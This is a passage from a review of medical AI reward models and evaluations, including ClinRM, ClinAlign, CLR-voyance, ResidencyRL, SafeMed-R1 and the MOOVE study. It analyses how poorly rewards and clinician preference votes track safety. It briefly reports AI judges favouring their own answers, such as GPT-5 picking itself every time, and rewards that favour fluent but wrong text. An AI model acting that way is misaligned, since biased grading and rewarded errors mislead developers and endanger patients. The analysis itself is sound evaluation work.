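Zhou and colleagues take the drop as a sign that tests on pairs overestimate how well reward models match counsellors' preferences. But much of the drop is expected, because a model that is right 86.5% of the time would get four independent comparisons in a row right only 56% of the time, and 67% is better than that. Either way, accuracy on pairs is a poor guide to how often a reward model will pick a bad draft from a larger set.

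Six leading models were also more accurate on pairs where the therapist misbehaved openly, for example by judging or not listening (85.8% on average), than on pairs where the flaw concerned the effects of treatment, such as worsening problems or lost motivation (79.4%). These latter harms build up over several sessions, and a reviewer who sees only one message could miss them too.

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether reward models that did well on PRMB also selected better replies in use. The models' rankings on the two tests were fairly strongly correlated, at 0.70. But they measured reply quality with an automatic score of similarity to the counsellor's own reply, which they note does not fully capture whether a reply is therapeutically appropriate.

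### A reward model checked against clinicians

ClinRM comes closest to a direct comparison between reward scores and clinicians' judgements, although it did not learn from clinicians' choices. Five psychiatry experts wrote a rubric, which GPT-5 used to generate 18,569 questions and answers from 4,474 psychiatry articles. ClinRM learned from these examples to score answers on seven criteria: the cause of the illness, the symptoms, the examination findings, the possible diagnoses, the treatment plan, clarity and organisation.

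An answer earns 2 points for each content criterion it meets and 0 for each it does not. Clarity and organisation each earn +1 or −1. Content accounts for 10 of the 14 points between the best and worst possible totals, so clinical accuracy has more influence overall than presentation, as Lin and colleagues say. But the difference between failing and passing is 2 points on every criterion. A clear, well-organised answer whose only content error is the wrong treatment plan scores 10, while a muddled, badly organised answer with all its content correct scores 8. Training favours answers that score above the average of the others for the same question, so between these two it would favour the one with the wrong treatment.

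To validate ClinRM, three clinicians scored pairs of answers to 521 psychiatry exam questions. One answer in each pair came from Qwen3-8B, an open model, and the other from the same model after training with ClinRM. The clinicians did not know which was which. Lin and colleagues converted the clinicians' scores and ClinRM's into preferences, then counted how often the two agreed where neither recorded a tie:

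| Criterion | Pairs where both had a preference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and completeness | 205 | 71.7% |
| Clarity and concision | 152 | 100% |
| Organisation and logical coherence | 72 | 97.2% |

ClinRM agreed with clinicians least on accuracy, the criterion that matters most for a patient's safety, and even the 71.7% agreement there may overstate how well it judges accuracy. The clinicians found fewer clinical errors in the trained model's answer on 48.9% of questions and more on 22.3%. A rule that always preferred the trained model would therefore have matched the clinicians on about 69% of the questions where they saw a difference in accuracy, and on around 96% of those where they saw a difference in clarity or organisation. These figures are approximate because they use average scores on all 521 questions, while the validation used majority preferences on fewer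 questions. But they suggest that much of the agreement could come from ClinRM favouring the model it was used to train. Comparing pairs of answers from the same model would be a harder test.

ClinRM and the clinicians also saw the correct answer to each question, but a reward model that screens replies to real patients has to work without that information.

### Clearer answers that were wrong

Clinicians scored the trained model's answers as clearer on 63.9% of questions and better organised on 44.7%, and scored very few as worse on either measure. Accuracy on the full set of 1,737 exam questions also rose, but only from about 28% to 32%. Lin and colleagues had chosen these questions because many language models got them wrong. Medical students averaged 31% on the same set.

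The most revealing cases for acceptability are those where the original model was right and the trained one was wrong. On these questions, clinicians scored the trained model's answers 1.88 points lower for accuracy on average, but 0.38 higher for clarity and 0.25 higher for organisation. These clinicians were shown the correct answer and rated accuracy separately. A busy doctor skimming a draft has neither safeguard, and fluent writing could make the mistake harder to catch.

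None of this text was meant for patients. Lin and colleagues list tests on crisis messages and on drugs that are unsafe for particular patients as future work. They also say that clinical use would need clear ways to express uncertainty, refuse, and pass a case to a human.

### Preference training for safety

Developers can also use preference training to make a model refuse harmful requests, a goal that has little to do with which answer a doctor finds more useful. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2026) trained four open medical models this way in *The Aloe Family recipe for open and specialized healthcare LLMs*. In the preference stage, they used DPO and 276,000 samples to try to make the models safer and more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

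They tested this with malicious prompts, separately from the experts' evaluation. The separation is sensible, because comparing two answers about ankle swelling doesn't show a doctor how a model responds to a request for dangerous advice. A preference for Aloe's answers also could not be credited to DPO alone. The recipe includes supervised fine-tuning on medical data and merges several versions of each model, and either step could affect which answers doctors prefer.

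Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues call expert preferences a strong signal of whether users will adopt a model, but warn that any group of experts is small and has its own biases, and that people tend to prefer longer explanations. Doctors can also adopt a model without finding all its outputs acceptable, since a doctor may happily use a tool every day while correcting much of what it writes. The team released the models for research only.

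### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare reward scores with clinicians' decisions to accept or reject text meant for patients, but some of the data for a partial comparison already exist. Lin and colleagues had scores from both ClinRM and three clinicians for 1,042 separate answers, but they converted the scores into preferences, which discarded the information about whether each answer was good enough. With the original scores, they could check how often the clinicians found no clinical errors in the answers with the highest ClinRM scores. Zhang and colleagues could similarly run their reward model on the 100 replies their therapists scored and see whether the replies with the lowest safety scores also received low rewards.

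Neither check would show whether a clinician would send the text, and 100 replies are too few to learn much about rare failures. But the developers could find out, without hiring anyone new, whether the reward model gave high scores to replies the therapists considered unsafe, in which case it would have failed as a filter.

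## Models trained on clinician-checked rubrics, and how clinicians rated them

Rubrics avoid one weakness of preference scores because the grader marks each answer separately, so two bad answers to the same question can both get low marks. Some developers now train medical models on clinician-checked rubrics, and a few have asked clinicians to judge the resulting answers. Models with high rubric scores still wrote answers that a clinician would have good reason to reject, including some that described the wrong patient.

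### From criteria to a reward

Each criterion in a rubric is a statement that an answer either meets or does not, such as "asks whether she is short of breath". It carries positive points if it describes something helpful and negative points if it describes something harmful. A grader, usually another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets. Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026), in *CLR-voyance*, compute the reward as

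$$r = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_{i\,\text{met}} p_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$. The top line adds up the points for every criterion the answer meets, including the negative ones. The bottom line is the most an answer could earn. Clipping turns any result below 0 into 0.

Here is an invented rubric for the woman whose ankles swelled on amlodipine. Answers A and B are from the original example. Answer C includes everything in A but adds that the swelling is harmless. Answer D is safe but doesn't mention the tablets.

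| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether she is short of breath | +8 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tells her to keep taking the tablets until the clinic calls | +8 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Explains that swelling is a common side effect | +4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says the swelling is harmless | −6 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 20/20 = 1.00 | −6/20, clipped to 0 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 12/20 = 0.60 |

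A clinician could make D ready to send by adding one sentence. C gets the higher reward even though it might lead the patient to ignore a sign of heart failure. A penalty of 10 points instead of 6 would reverse this, but the same penalty matters less in a longer rubric. If the positive criteria were worth 100 points, a 10-point penalty would lower C's reward by only a tenth of the maximum.

Clipping also gives B a score of 0, the same as a blank reply would get. Training would therefore not favour the blank reply, even though it is less likely to hurt the patient.

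### What a HealthBench score measures

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies this scoring rule to 5,000 health conversations, some with patients or other lay people and some with clinicians. Each conversation has its own criteria, and in the standard set-up GPT-4.1 grades answers against them. A score of 50% means that the answers earned half the available points on average, not that half of them were acceptable.

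The score also depends on how well the grader matches physicians. Nagar and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a grader on their own hospital cases, using criteria that four physicians had reviewed. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians on 76.9% of the criteria. The physicians marked roughly 72% of criteria as met, so a grader that passed everything would have agreed with them almost as often. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.41 between GPT-4.1 and the physicians and 0.70 among the physicians themselves. Agreement may be better on HealthBench conversations, which are shorter than hospital records and have different criteria.

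### What physicians added to AI-drafted rubrics

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much physicians can improve rubrics drafted by an AI system. They used GPT-5.1 to pick out 7,034 medical questions from public datasets in which ordinary users had chosen between two answers. Three physicians then chose between the same two answers for each question, and all three agreed on 55.2% of the questions. Individual physicians matched the original users only 60% to 64% of the time, so developers who train on public votes are training on preferences noticeably different from physicians'.

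GPT-5.1 drafted 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on the answer most of the physicians preferred. One physician then suggested corrections, and a second audited the result. If they disagreed, the rubric went through another round. About three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round.

The 111 physicians included attendings and chief physicians, and the work took 632 hours in total. If that covers every step, physicians spent about 5.4 minutes per question making three choices and reviewing the criteria at least twice. That is enough time to catch an obvious error but probably not to check a dose or a guideline.

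The drafting prompt also asked for criteria "in positive, additive form". An answer scored this way loses no points for a dangerous claim unless a criterion requires that claim to be absent. Physicians could add such criteria, but the drafts they were given listed things to include.

Lyu and colleagues trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on the drafts and on the physicians' versions. They compared the results on HealthBench, on its harder subset, and on the safety and ethics questions of another medical test, LLMEval-Med:

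| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench-Hard | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Physicians' versions | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |

On the harder subset, the drafts alone produced 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained. The physicians' edits added more on HealthBench as a whole, at 4.1 points. On safety and ethics, the model trained on the physicians' versions scored 3.6 points lower than the one trained on the drafts. The paper gives no margins of error, so this drop may be due to chance, but the result still does not support the claim that physician editing makes a reward safer.

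The project's best-known figure, 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, comes from a larger model with 30 billion parameters, which scored 15.0% before training. OpenAI's o3 scored 31.6%, and Baichuan-M2, a specialised medical model, scored 34.7%. To train the larger model, Lyu and colleagues condensed the physicians' rubrics into 119 general principles. Under one principle, answers about problems that need an examination or a test should state the limits of remote advice and avoid a definite diagnosis. They used the principles to generate rubrics for another 16,872 questions, and no physician checked those rubrics one by one.

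Clinicians did not judge the final answers from any of these models. An AI grader, Qwen3-32B, supplied the reward during training, and other AI graders scored the tests. Lyu and colleagues chose Qwen3-32B because it agreed with GPT-4.1, another AI grader, on 87.6% of criteria. ClinAlign therefore provides evidence about physicians' preferences and rubrics, but not about whether physicians would accept the trained models' answers.

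### A rubric based on what the hospital did next

CLR-voyance goes further, because physicians compared its answers with other models', marked them against rubrics and wrote down what was wrong. Nagar and colleagues built it from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised hospital records. They split the record of each patient's stay at a random point and gave the whole record to Qwen3-32B, which wrote a question that a doctor might face at that point, a reference answer, and a rubric informed by what the hospital team did afterwards. The model being trained was given only the part of the record before the split.

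This connects the reward to the care a real patient received, which few medical rubrics do. But the care team's next step was not always the best one. Nagar and colleagues tried to limit this problem by excluding patients who were readmitted or died within two years. As a result, the training and test cases leave out many of the patients whom a bad recommendation would harm most.

On nearly 8,000 test admissions, CLR-voyance's main model scored 84.91% and GPT-5 scored 77.83%. The comparison favours CLR-voyance because Qwen3-32B wrote and graded the rubrics in both training and testing. CLR-voyance's answers were also longer, at about 8,300 characters against 3,000. Nagar and colleagues attribute the length to the reward, which encourages the model to list every clinical step it can.

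By itself, training on the reward raised the original model's score only from about 75% to 78%. The other seven points of improvement came when the developers merged the trained model's weights with the original's. A high final score is therefore weak evidence that training on the rubric reward improved the model much.

### Surgeons and family doctors chose differently

Two orthopaedic surgeons and two family doctors compared answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each pair had one senior member, an attending, and one junior, a resident or fellow. The paper gives no years of practice. The surgeons judged cases involving the spine or orthopaedics, and the family doctors judged cases involving obesity. The table shows how often they preferred CLR-voyance:

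| Opponent | Surgeons | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, the model before training | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% |

The surgeons rated CLR-voyance far above GPT-5, but the family doctors' ratings showed no difference between the two. The family doctors agreed with each other on only 47.4% of the comparisons that both of them judged, while the surgeons agreed on 78.2%.

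The surgeons may have preferred CLR-voyance without reading the answers closely. Their median times per case were 13 and 18 seconds, while an answer of 8,300 characters takes about five minutes to read. Unless the timer missed much of their reading, they usually decided after only a quick look, and they chose the longer answer in 88.9% of their decisive votes. The family doctors' medians were 36 and 55 seconds, also too short to read two full answers and a patient's record.

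None of these votes shows whether an answer was fit to use. Under the physicians' instructions, a tie could mean that the two answers were equally good or equally bad.

### Preferred answers with serious errors

In another round, the same physicians marked CLR-voyance's answers one at a time, using cases from the same pool. They first corrected the rubric without seeing the answer, then decided whether the answer met each criterion. The surgeons judged that the answers met 55.6% of the accuracy criteria. The family doctors, who had favored the model much less in the comparisons, put the figure at 75.8%.

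The surgeons may have marked more harshly because they set a stricter standard. One of them rewrote 33 criteria and added 30, several of which required the answer to start with a physical examination or recognise that the patient had just had an operation. The other surgeon made few changes and the family doctors made none. Nagar and colleagues anonymised the four physicians, so readers cannot tell whether the surgeon who made the most changes was the senior or the junior one. Even if the surgeons' standard was stricter, a model can win 86% of comparisons while its answers fail nearly half of their accuracy tests.

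The physicians' written comments, most of them by one family doctor, describe errors that would make many answers unusable. In 14 of the roughly 66 cases this doctor reviewed, the answer described a 45-year-old man having a heart attack, although some of the actual patients were women in their seventies. Nagar and colleagues suspect that the underlying model had memorised the case. Other comments report invented test results, and recommendations for clot-dissolving drugs or emergency heart procedures that nothing in the record supported.

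Omissions were also common. Physicians complained that answers ignored a patient's advanced age, and one surgeon noted that the model had described a 91-year-old as 45. Some answers proposed new drugs without mentioning those the patient already took, which could lead to a dangerous interaction. Some also contained stray Chinese characters or the model's working notes ("Wait", "Hmm").

A physician asked to accept or reject an answer about the wrong patient would reject it. But in the comparison round, physicians reported wrong or nonsensical output in only two of about 1,000 comparisons. They may have noticed more errors without reporting them, since such a report was listed on the form as a reason to discard the case. Still, the contrast suggests that asking physicians which answer is better is a poor way to find out what is wrong with either.

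The physicians also disagreed about whether long answers were a fault. One surgeon approved of the exhaustive lists because "missing something is medical negligence". A family doctor wanted the answer in the first lines, followed by the few tests that mattered, because no hospital can afford to order every test.

### How closely the reward matched the physicians' marks

Nagar and colleagues also scored each answer twice with the same formula, once using Qwen3-32B's decisions on the criteria and once using the physicians'. This directly compares a training reward with clinicians' judgement of the same text, although the physicians were marking criteria, not deciding whether to use the answer.

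The reward's scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the physicians' scores, so they account for only about a quarter of the variation in them. The correlation was somewhat higher for the surgeons (0.57) than for the family doctors (0.43). A clinic that used the reward to decide which drafts to release would therefore make many decisions its own physicians disagreed with.

Qwen3-32B's kappa with the physicians was 0.42 on individual criteria. The paper calls this "substantial", but 0.42 is moderate on the scale it cites. Agreement was highest on accuracy (0.53) and lowest on communication (0.24). This is better for patient safety than the pattern for ClinRM, the psychiatry reward model, which agreed with clinicians least on accuracy.

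The criteria for harmful content performed worst. The physicians considered 89% of all the AI-written criteria relevant, but kept only 27 of the 71 that carried negative points. They also found 14 instances where an answer did what one of these criteria warned against, or 20% of the 71, while Qwen3-32B's rate on the full test was 1.3%. The true gap may be smaller because the two samples differ and the instructions for marking negative criteria were confusing. A reward that relies on badly chosen harm criteria and misses many violations offers little protection against harmful answers.

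### Automatic judges that reversed the surgeons' choices

Nagar and colleagues also tested whether five language models could stand in for the physicians, using comparisons where both physicians had made the same choice. The models matched the family doctors 69% to 86% of the time on the obesity cases and the surgeons 43% to 78% of the time on the spine cases.

The model judges agreed with the surgeons much less often when comparing CLR-voyance with GPT-5 on spine cases. The two surgeons agreed on a winner in 24 comparisons and chose CLR-voyance in all of them. GPT-5, acting as a judge, chose its own answer every time. Nagar and colleagues attribute this to self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own writing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B also disagreed with the surgeons about nine times out of ten. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, agreed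 with them most often, but in only 41% of the comparisons.

The surgeons may have valued thoroughness that the automatic judges treated as padding, or the judges may have detected errors that the surgeons missed in a quick look. Either way, a developer who relied on these judges instead of the surgeons would have made the opposite choice of model.

### Notes that a clinician can change

CLR-voyance writes for hospital staff, not for patients. A partner hospital has used it for more than six months to draft parts of inpatient notes, including assessments and plans, and it produces thousands of notes a day. Clinicians choose which parts the model drafts, then accept or edit the text before saving it to the record.

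In each of these decisions, the clinician comes close to judging whether a draft is acceptable, with a real patient in mind. A record of which drafts clinicians accepted unchanged, alongside the reward for each, would be more informative than another round of comparisons. The paper's main deployment figure, 1.03 trillion tokens processed, measures how much the hospital uses the system, not how often clinicians accept a draft or how carefully they read it first.

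### Training through simulated consultations

In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a model based on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to conduct whole consultations, which brings the reward closer to direct patient use. The model talked to simulated patients for up to 60 turns, documented the visit and planned treatment. Earlier systems such as Doctor-R1 trained on conversations of about ten turns.

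The simulated patients can be deliberately difficult. One, Wendi, is a 33-year-old whose lips have swollen overnight. She says she takes "a blood pressure pill" but names it only if the model asks directly. The name matters because some blood-pressure drugs can cause dangerous swelling of the face and throat. A reward for a single reply could not teach the model to keep asking for information that Wendi withholds.

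After each consultation, an AI grader scored the model on six areas:

- diagnosis
- management
- completeness of screening
- communication with the patient
- documentation
- conversational style

It also applied separate penalties for safety failures. The developers used 57,000 generated scenarios, including some where the patient tried to mislead the model.

Board-certified clinicians then compared the trained model with the same model before this training in 97 cases, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's overall performance in 87.6% of cases. Its advantage was largest for how completely it gathered information (90.7%) and smaller for how appropriate its management plan was (75.3%).

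The result is encouraging for a system that would talk to patients alone, since nobody else would be there to ask a question it missed. But patients act on the management plan, and in about 24 of the 97 cases the clinicians did not prefer the trained model's plan. They may have thought both plans were good, or that the trained model's was worse. Before letting patients use the system, a hospital would need to know which, and whether any of the plans were unsafe.

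In automatically scored tests with difficult patients, the share of cases with a diagnostic score of at least 4 out of 5 rose from 81% to 88%, leaving 12% below that level. The model also missed 31% fewer red flags, the warning signs of a serious condition, so it would still miss about 69 of every 100 it used to miss.

Liévin and colleagues say that the system needs testing with real patients before anyone can judge its clinical value. The clinicians' preferences support the researchers' claim that the training improved the model, but do not establish that it is safe enough for patients to use without supervision. That would require a verdict on each consultation and a far larger sample.

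### Senior reviewers and junior auditors

Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) trained SafeMed-R1, a Chinese medical model based on Qwen3-32B, mainly by supervised fine-tuning on exam-style questions with written explanations, which physicians had scored and corrected. The reviewers who checked this data were mostly junior, while those who judged the model's answers were senior.

For a later stage, Ding and colleagues wrote about 10,000 prompts designed to obtain harmful or improper medical help, and a reward model scored the answers against criteria from medical ethics. The reward was not based on the physicians' scores for the explanations. This approach suits requests that the model should refuse, but it gives little guidance on an ordinary question about swollen ankles, where refusing to help could cause harm.

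To test the finished model, two senior clinicians and a clinical pharmacist rated answers to 30 invented cases, each with a hidden medication problem. One case describes a 68-year-old woman with yellow vision, nausea and palpitations. She takes digoxin, a heart drug that can be toxic, and amiodarone, which can raise digoxin levels. Her potassium is low, and she has been taking an antibiotic for a cold. The answer had to identify the cause of the digoxin poisoning and suggest how to manage it.

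Five residents in their first or second year after medical school answered the same cases. The panel rated each answer from 1 to 5 on four qualities without knowing who had written it. For medical correctness, SafeMed-R1 averaged 4.73 and the residents 4.53, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). SafeMed-R1 did clearly better on medication safety, agreement with guidelines and clinical usefulness, with a median of 5 against the residents' 4.

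These ratings are more relevant to acceptability than the comparisons for ResidencyRL because they are absolute and come from senior reviewers, but the average is misleading. The paper gives a spread of 0.83 around SafeMed-R1's correctness score. If this is a standard deviation, as it usually is, at least one of its 30 answers must have scored about 2.3 or lower, because the scale stops at 5. For example, 27 perfect scores and three of just over 2 would produce roughly the same average and spread. The residents' spread was narrower, at 0.68, and could occur without any score below about 3.6. SafeMed-R1 may therefore have made fewer but worse mistakes than the residents.

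Outperforming first- and second-year residents is also a low standard for releasing answers to patients, because residents normally work under senior doctors who can correct a bad plan before it reaches the patient. The study did not include answers from experienced physicians or from the model before training, so it cannot show how far SafeMed-R1 is from independent practice or how much the training helped.

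The training data had far less input from senior doctors. Ding and colleagues describe all 160 physicians who audited it as "independent practitioners or staff physicians", but their own breakdown lists 90% as residents and 10% as chief medical officers. Residents in their third year or later made up 43% of the auditors. Another 47% were first- or second-year residents, the same stage of training as the doctors SafeMed-R1 outperformed.

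At least two licensed clinicians approved each of the 311,088 items that remained after checking. That is about 3,900 approvals per physician in two months, or 65 a day without a day off. The physicians left 81% of the items unedited. Many of these were probably sound, but at that pace an approval is weak evidence that a clinician checked the reasoning carefully.

Ding and colleagues also report expert opinions on two answers written for patients. In one case, a patient wants to treat a metabolic disorder with extreme fasting and alternative remedies. SafeMed-R1 refuses, explains the dangers and suggests safer changes to diet and lifestyle. In the other, a patient whose mild heart symptoms are controlled by medication asks about invasive surgery, and the model explains why it isn't indicated. The experts judged the refusal justified and the explanations of risk sound in both cases. This comes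 close to accepting the answers for use with patients, but the developers chose the two cases to illustrate the model's behaviour, so they don't show how often experts would accept its other answers.

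## Preference votes compared with safety ratings from the same clinicians

When clinicians choose between two answers and also rate each one for safety, researchers can check whether they chose the answer they rated safer. Elhassan and colleagues did this with data from their MOOVE platform. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries made 26,804 blinded choices between answers from 13 language models and gave over 376,000 ratings on separate criteria.

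The 9,236 prompts ranged from short questions to full case descriptions and covered 76 specialties. The paper doesn't give the clinicians' grades or years of practice, so the results can't show how senior clinicians vote. The study covers only the link between preferring an answer and rating it as safe.

Clinicians rated each answer on this scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| +2 | Strong |
| +1 | Generally good, with minor issues |
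| 0 | Mixed, or adequate only in some contexts |
| −1 | Notable issues that could mislead, or key constraints left out |
| −2 | Dangerous or materially misleading |

The bottom two scores count as failures. Elhassan and colleagues focus on harmlessness, which means avoiding dangerous recommendations, and accuracy, which includes agreement with current guidelines.

### How often a choice went against a safety rating

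For 5,168 pairs, about a fifth of the total, the data were complete enough to compare the choice with the ratings. Elhassan and colleagues counted how often the clinician had rated the chosen answer as worse than the rejected one, and how often as no better. The "no better" figures were 46.0% for harmlessness and 39.0% for accuracy, but they include ties. Separating the ties gives a clearer picture:

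| Criterion | Chosen answer rated better | Tie | Chosen answer rated worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

When clinicians gave two answers different scores, they chose the one they rated less harmful about 93% of the time and the one they rated more accurate about 97% of the time. The paper's title, *Preferred, Not Safer*, suggests much weaker agreement than this.

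The ties are the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. In 19.8% of pairs, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria, so something else must have decided the vote. A tie at +2 is harmless, but a tie at −1 produces a preference pair whose preferred answer is unsafe. The paper does not report how many ties were of each kind.

It also does not report how often the chosen answer scored −1 or below. That figure would be the study's best estimate of how often clinicians prefer an answer they would not want a patient to read, and the existing data should be enough to calculate it.

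The agreement may also be close partly because the same clinician chose between the answers and rated them. A clinician who has decided that answer A is better may give it higher marks on everything. Consistent with this, answers that failed on accuracy or harmlessness also scored lower on all the other criteria, though they may have been bad answers overall. Ratings from a second group of clinicians would be a stronger test of whether preferences match safety ratings.

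### Whether clinicians preferred less safe models

Elhassan and colleagues also compare whole models. The preference scores below come from the Bradley–Terry model, and the other columns show failure rates:

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
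| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, also had the most harmlessness failures. In their conclusion, Elhassan and colleagues contrast its 18.0% failure rate with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came second in preference. The two models' preference scores were so close that the Bradley–Terry formula gives a clinician only a 52% chance of preferring GPT-OSS-120B. A hospital could not use the preference ranking to tell which of the two is safer, even though one failed two and a half times as often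 as the other. This comparison doesn't show that clinicians favour unsafe models, and the third most preferred model had the fewest harmlessness failures.

The paper also states that some of the most preferred models had negative average scores for harmlessness and accuracy. But in its table, no model has a negative average for harmlessness, and only Qwen-VL Max, which ranked ninth in preference, has one for accuracy (−0.09).

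One figure in the paper gives a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but it is unclear whether the calculation used preference scores or ranks. If it used scores, preferred models failed less often, which contradicts the paper's title; if it used ranks, with 1 as the most preferred, they failed more often. The twelve rows above support neither reading, because preference score and failure rate are almost unrelated in them (a correlation of −0.06). The table omits a thirteenth model from the study, but even the most extreme result for that model could move the rank correlation only to about −0.27, far from the −0.64 in the figure.

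Twelve models are too few to show whether the models clinicians prefer are safer. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.06 runs from roughly −0.6 to +0.5, so preferred models could be noticeably safer or less safe.

A bigger problem is that the models answered different questions. Five of them also received questions with images, including electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Clinicians judged that 86.9% of answers in ECG cardiology failed on accuracy, compared with 2.9% in reproductive health. All five models that read images had accuracy failure rates above 26%, and none of the other seven exceeded 18.4%. Differences in the accuracy column therefore mostly reflect whether a model had to read images.

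Across all twelve models, the correlation between preference and accuracy failures is −0.17, but among the seven that answered only text questions it is +0.72, which would support the paper's title. However, a correlation of that size could arise by chance with only seven models. The 0% failure rates for the two Llama models also probably come from very few ratings, since the confidence interval for Llama 3.3's average accuracy extends to 2.32 on a scale with a maximum of 2.

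Elhassan and colleagues warn that their table is not a direct comparison of models. The table is also hard to reconcile with some of their totals. They report harmlessness failures of 22.0% on shorter prompts and 36.9% on longer ones, but no model in the table exceeds 18.0%. To explain the difference, the model omitted from the table would have to account for a large share of the ratings and fail very often.

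The models named in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so the failure rates are a poor guide to systems hospitals might choose in late 2026. How clinicians vote probably changes more slowly than the models do.

### Reversing votes that contradict the ratings

Elhassan and colleagues propose a correction to the preference ranking. They reverse a clinician's vote for answer A if the same clinician scored answer B higher for harmlessness or accuracy, then refit the Bradley–Terry model. This changes the rank of several models.

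The correction is easy to apply, but it affects few votes. Clinicians' votes contradicted their harmlessness ratings in 4.0% of the fully rated pairs and their accuracy ratings in 2.1%, so the correction reverses at most about 6% of those votes. It also treats choosing an answer rated +1 over one rated +2 the same as choosing a dangerous answer over a safe one, and it reverses a vote for a much more accurate answer even if the other answer is only slightly safer.

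The corrected ranking still doesn't separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. If A scores −1 and B scores −2, the vote for A stands. Developers could instead discard every pair in which the chosen answer scores below the failure threshold. They could also publish failure rates beside win rates, as Elhassan and colleagues recommend. The study did not train a model on corrected votes, so it can't show whether the correction would make answers safer.

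### Presentation or substance

To find out what else influenced the votes, Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict them from different kinds of information. They measured each prediction with McFadden's pseudo-$R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\ell}{\ell_0}$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the prediction makes the actual votes more probable, and $\ell_0$ is the log-likelihood of guessing at random. A value of 0 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The values are easier to compare as the probability that each prediction typically gives to the clinician's actual choice, which is $0.5^{\,1-R^2}$:

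| Information used | $R^2$ | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer, or escalating the case | 0.0002 | 50% |
| Ratings for accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, and ratings for clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. The difference between 73% and 75% is small, and the paper reports no margin of error. The surface group also included three kinds of information, compared with two in the safety group.

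The two groups also overlap. Their values add up to 1.139, much more than the 0.731 for all the information together, which would not happen if they measured separate things. Adding everything else to the safety ratings improves the prediction by only 0.18. Accurate answers also tended to be clear and complete, so the analysis can't show which quality the clinicians were responding to.

The conclusion depends heavily on classifying completeness as a surface feature. On the study's scale, leaving out key constraints counts as a failure, and the introduction lists omitted red flags among the errors that can lead to serious harm. A reply that asks the woman on amlodipine whether she is short of breath is safer because it is more complete. Moving completeness into the safety group could easily reverse the order of the two results. The paper doesn't show how well length or clarity predicts the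 votes when completeness is left out.

Few answers refused or escalated, so whether an answer did so could not have predicted many votes. The result for refusals therefore does not show that clinicians are indifferent to caution.

The surface group also explained more of the votes in individual specialties, with a 66% share in urology and 54% in internal medicine. Elhassan and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise does not stop clinicians from being swayed by fluent writing. They had no comparison group of non-clinicians, so expertise may still reduce this effect.

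### Does length win votes?

The preferred answers on MOOVE were longer on average. Among shorter answers, the models that clinicians preferred also tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.62), but among longer answers there was almost no correlation (0.01). Clinicians may miss errors and safety problems in long text. Or models may write more when a question is harder, which would also help explain why about half of the longer answers failed on harmlessness.

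In Wu and colleagues' MedArena votes, preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters and rejected ones 3,804. But after the researchers controlled for formatting and for which model had written each answer, length no longer predicted the vote, while bold text did. On the usual reading of their statistics, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than an otherwise evenly matched rival would win about 65% of the time. Answers with more lists were slightly less likely to win.

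Bold text may help an answer win votes, even if the bolded points are wrong, because clinicians skim. They spent a median of 55 seconds on each comparison, while reading both answers in full would take about five minutes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that wrong but persuasive answers could win too many votes.

Clinicians sometimes have good reason to value presentation, though, because a patient who misunderstands an accurate reply may still take the wrong dose. When MedArena's clinicians explained their votes on questions about communicating with patients, 60% of the reasons concerned presentation and clarity, although this figure comes from a small part of the 153 explanations they gave.

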